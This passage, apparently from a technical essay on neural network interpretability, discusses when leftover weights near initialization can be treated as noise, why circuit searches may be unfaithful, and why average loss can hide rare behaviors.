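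Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread breaks a single prediction into contributions from many connections, and reports that it is unclear which of them help the model in some context and which are noise that the model tolerates. Searching for a small working circuit can make this harder to tell, because the circuit may work as a result of the researcher's selection rather than training. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that similar searches succeed even in networks with random weights, as in the pruning experiments described earlier. Running the same search on a freshly initialized network would show how much selection alone can achieve.

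Treating the residue as noise is reasonable when the initial checkpoint confirms that it really is W₀, when the behavior of interest is a hard function of widely spread inputs, and when the refitted network works as well with a fresh draw. It is unsafe in several common situations:

- The learned change is small compared with W₀, as in lazy training, so the network may rely on tangent features.
- The behavior depends on a few strong directions, for which random features are efficient.
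- Training has selected or steered the random weights.
- The weights look random, but nobody has compared them with the initial checkpoint.

Even when the residue is noise, deleting it can change what the network computes. In the earlier one-step example, random weights smoothed a unit's response from erf(√3z) to erf(z). Without them, the network would respond too steeply, with a relative error of about 6%. A description of the network can replace the particular random values with their average effect, but someone editing the weights has to keep those values or refit the layers that depend on them.

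Average loss is a poor measure of rare behavior. An average increase of 0.01 could mean that loss rose slightly on every token, or that it rose by 10 on one token in a thousand. Anyone who plans to ignore the leftover weights when studying a rare behavior should first remove them and test the model on inputs that trigger that behavior.
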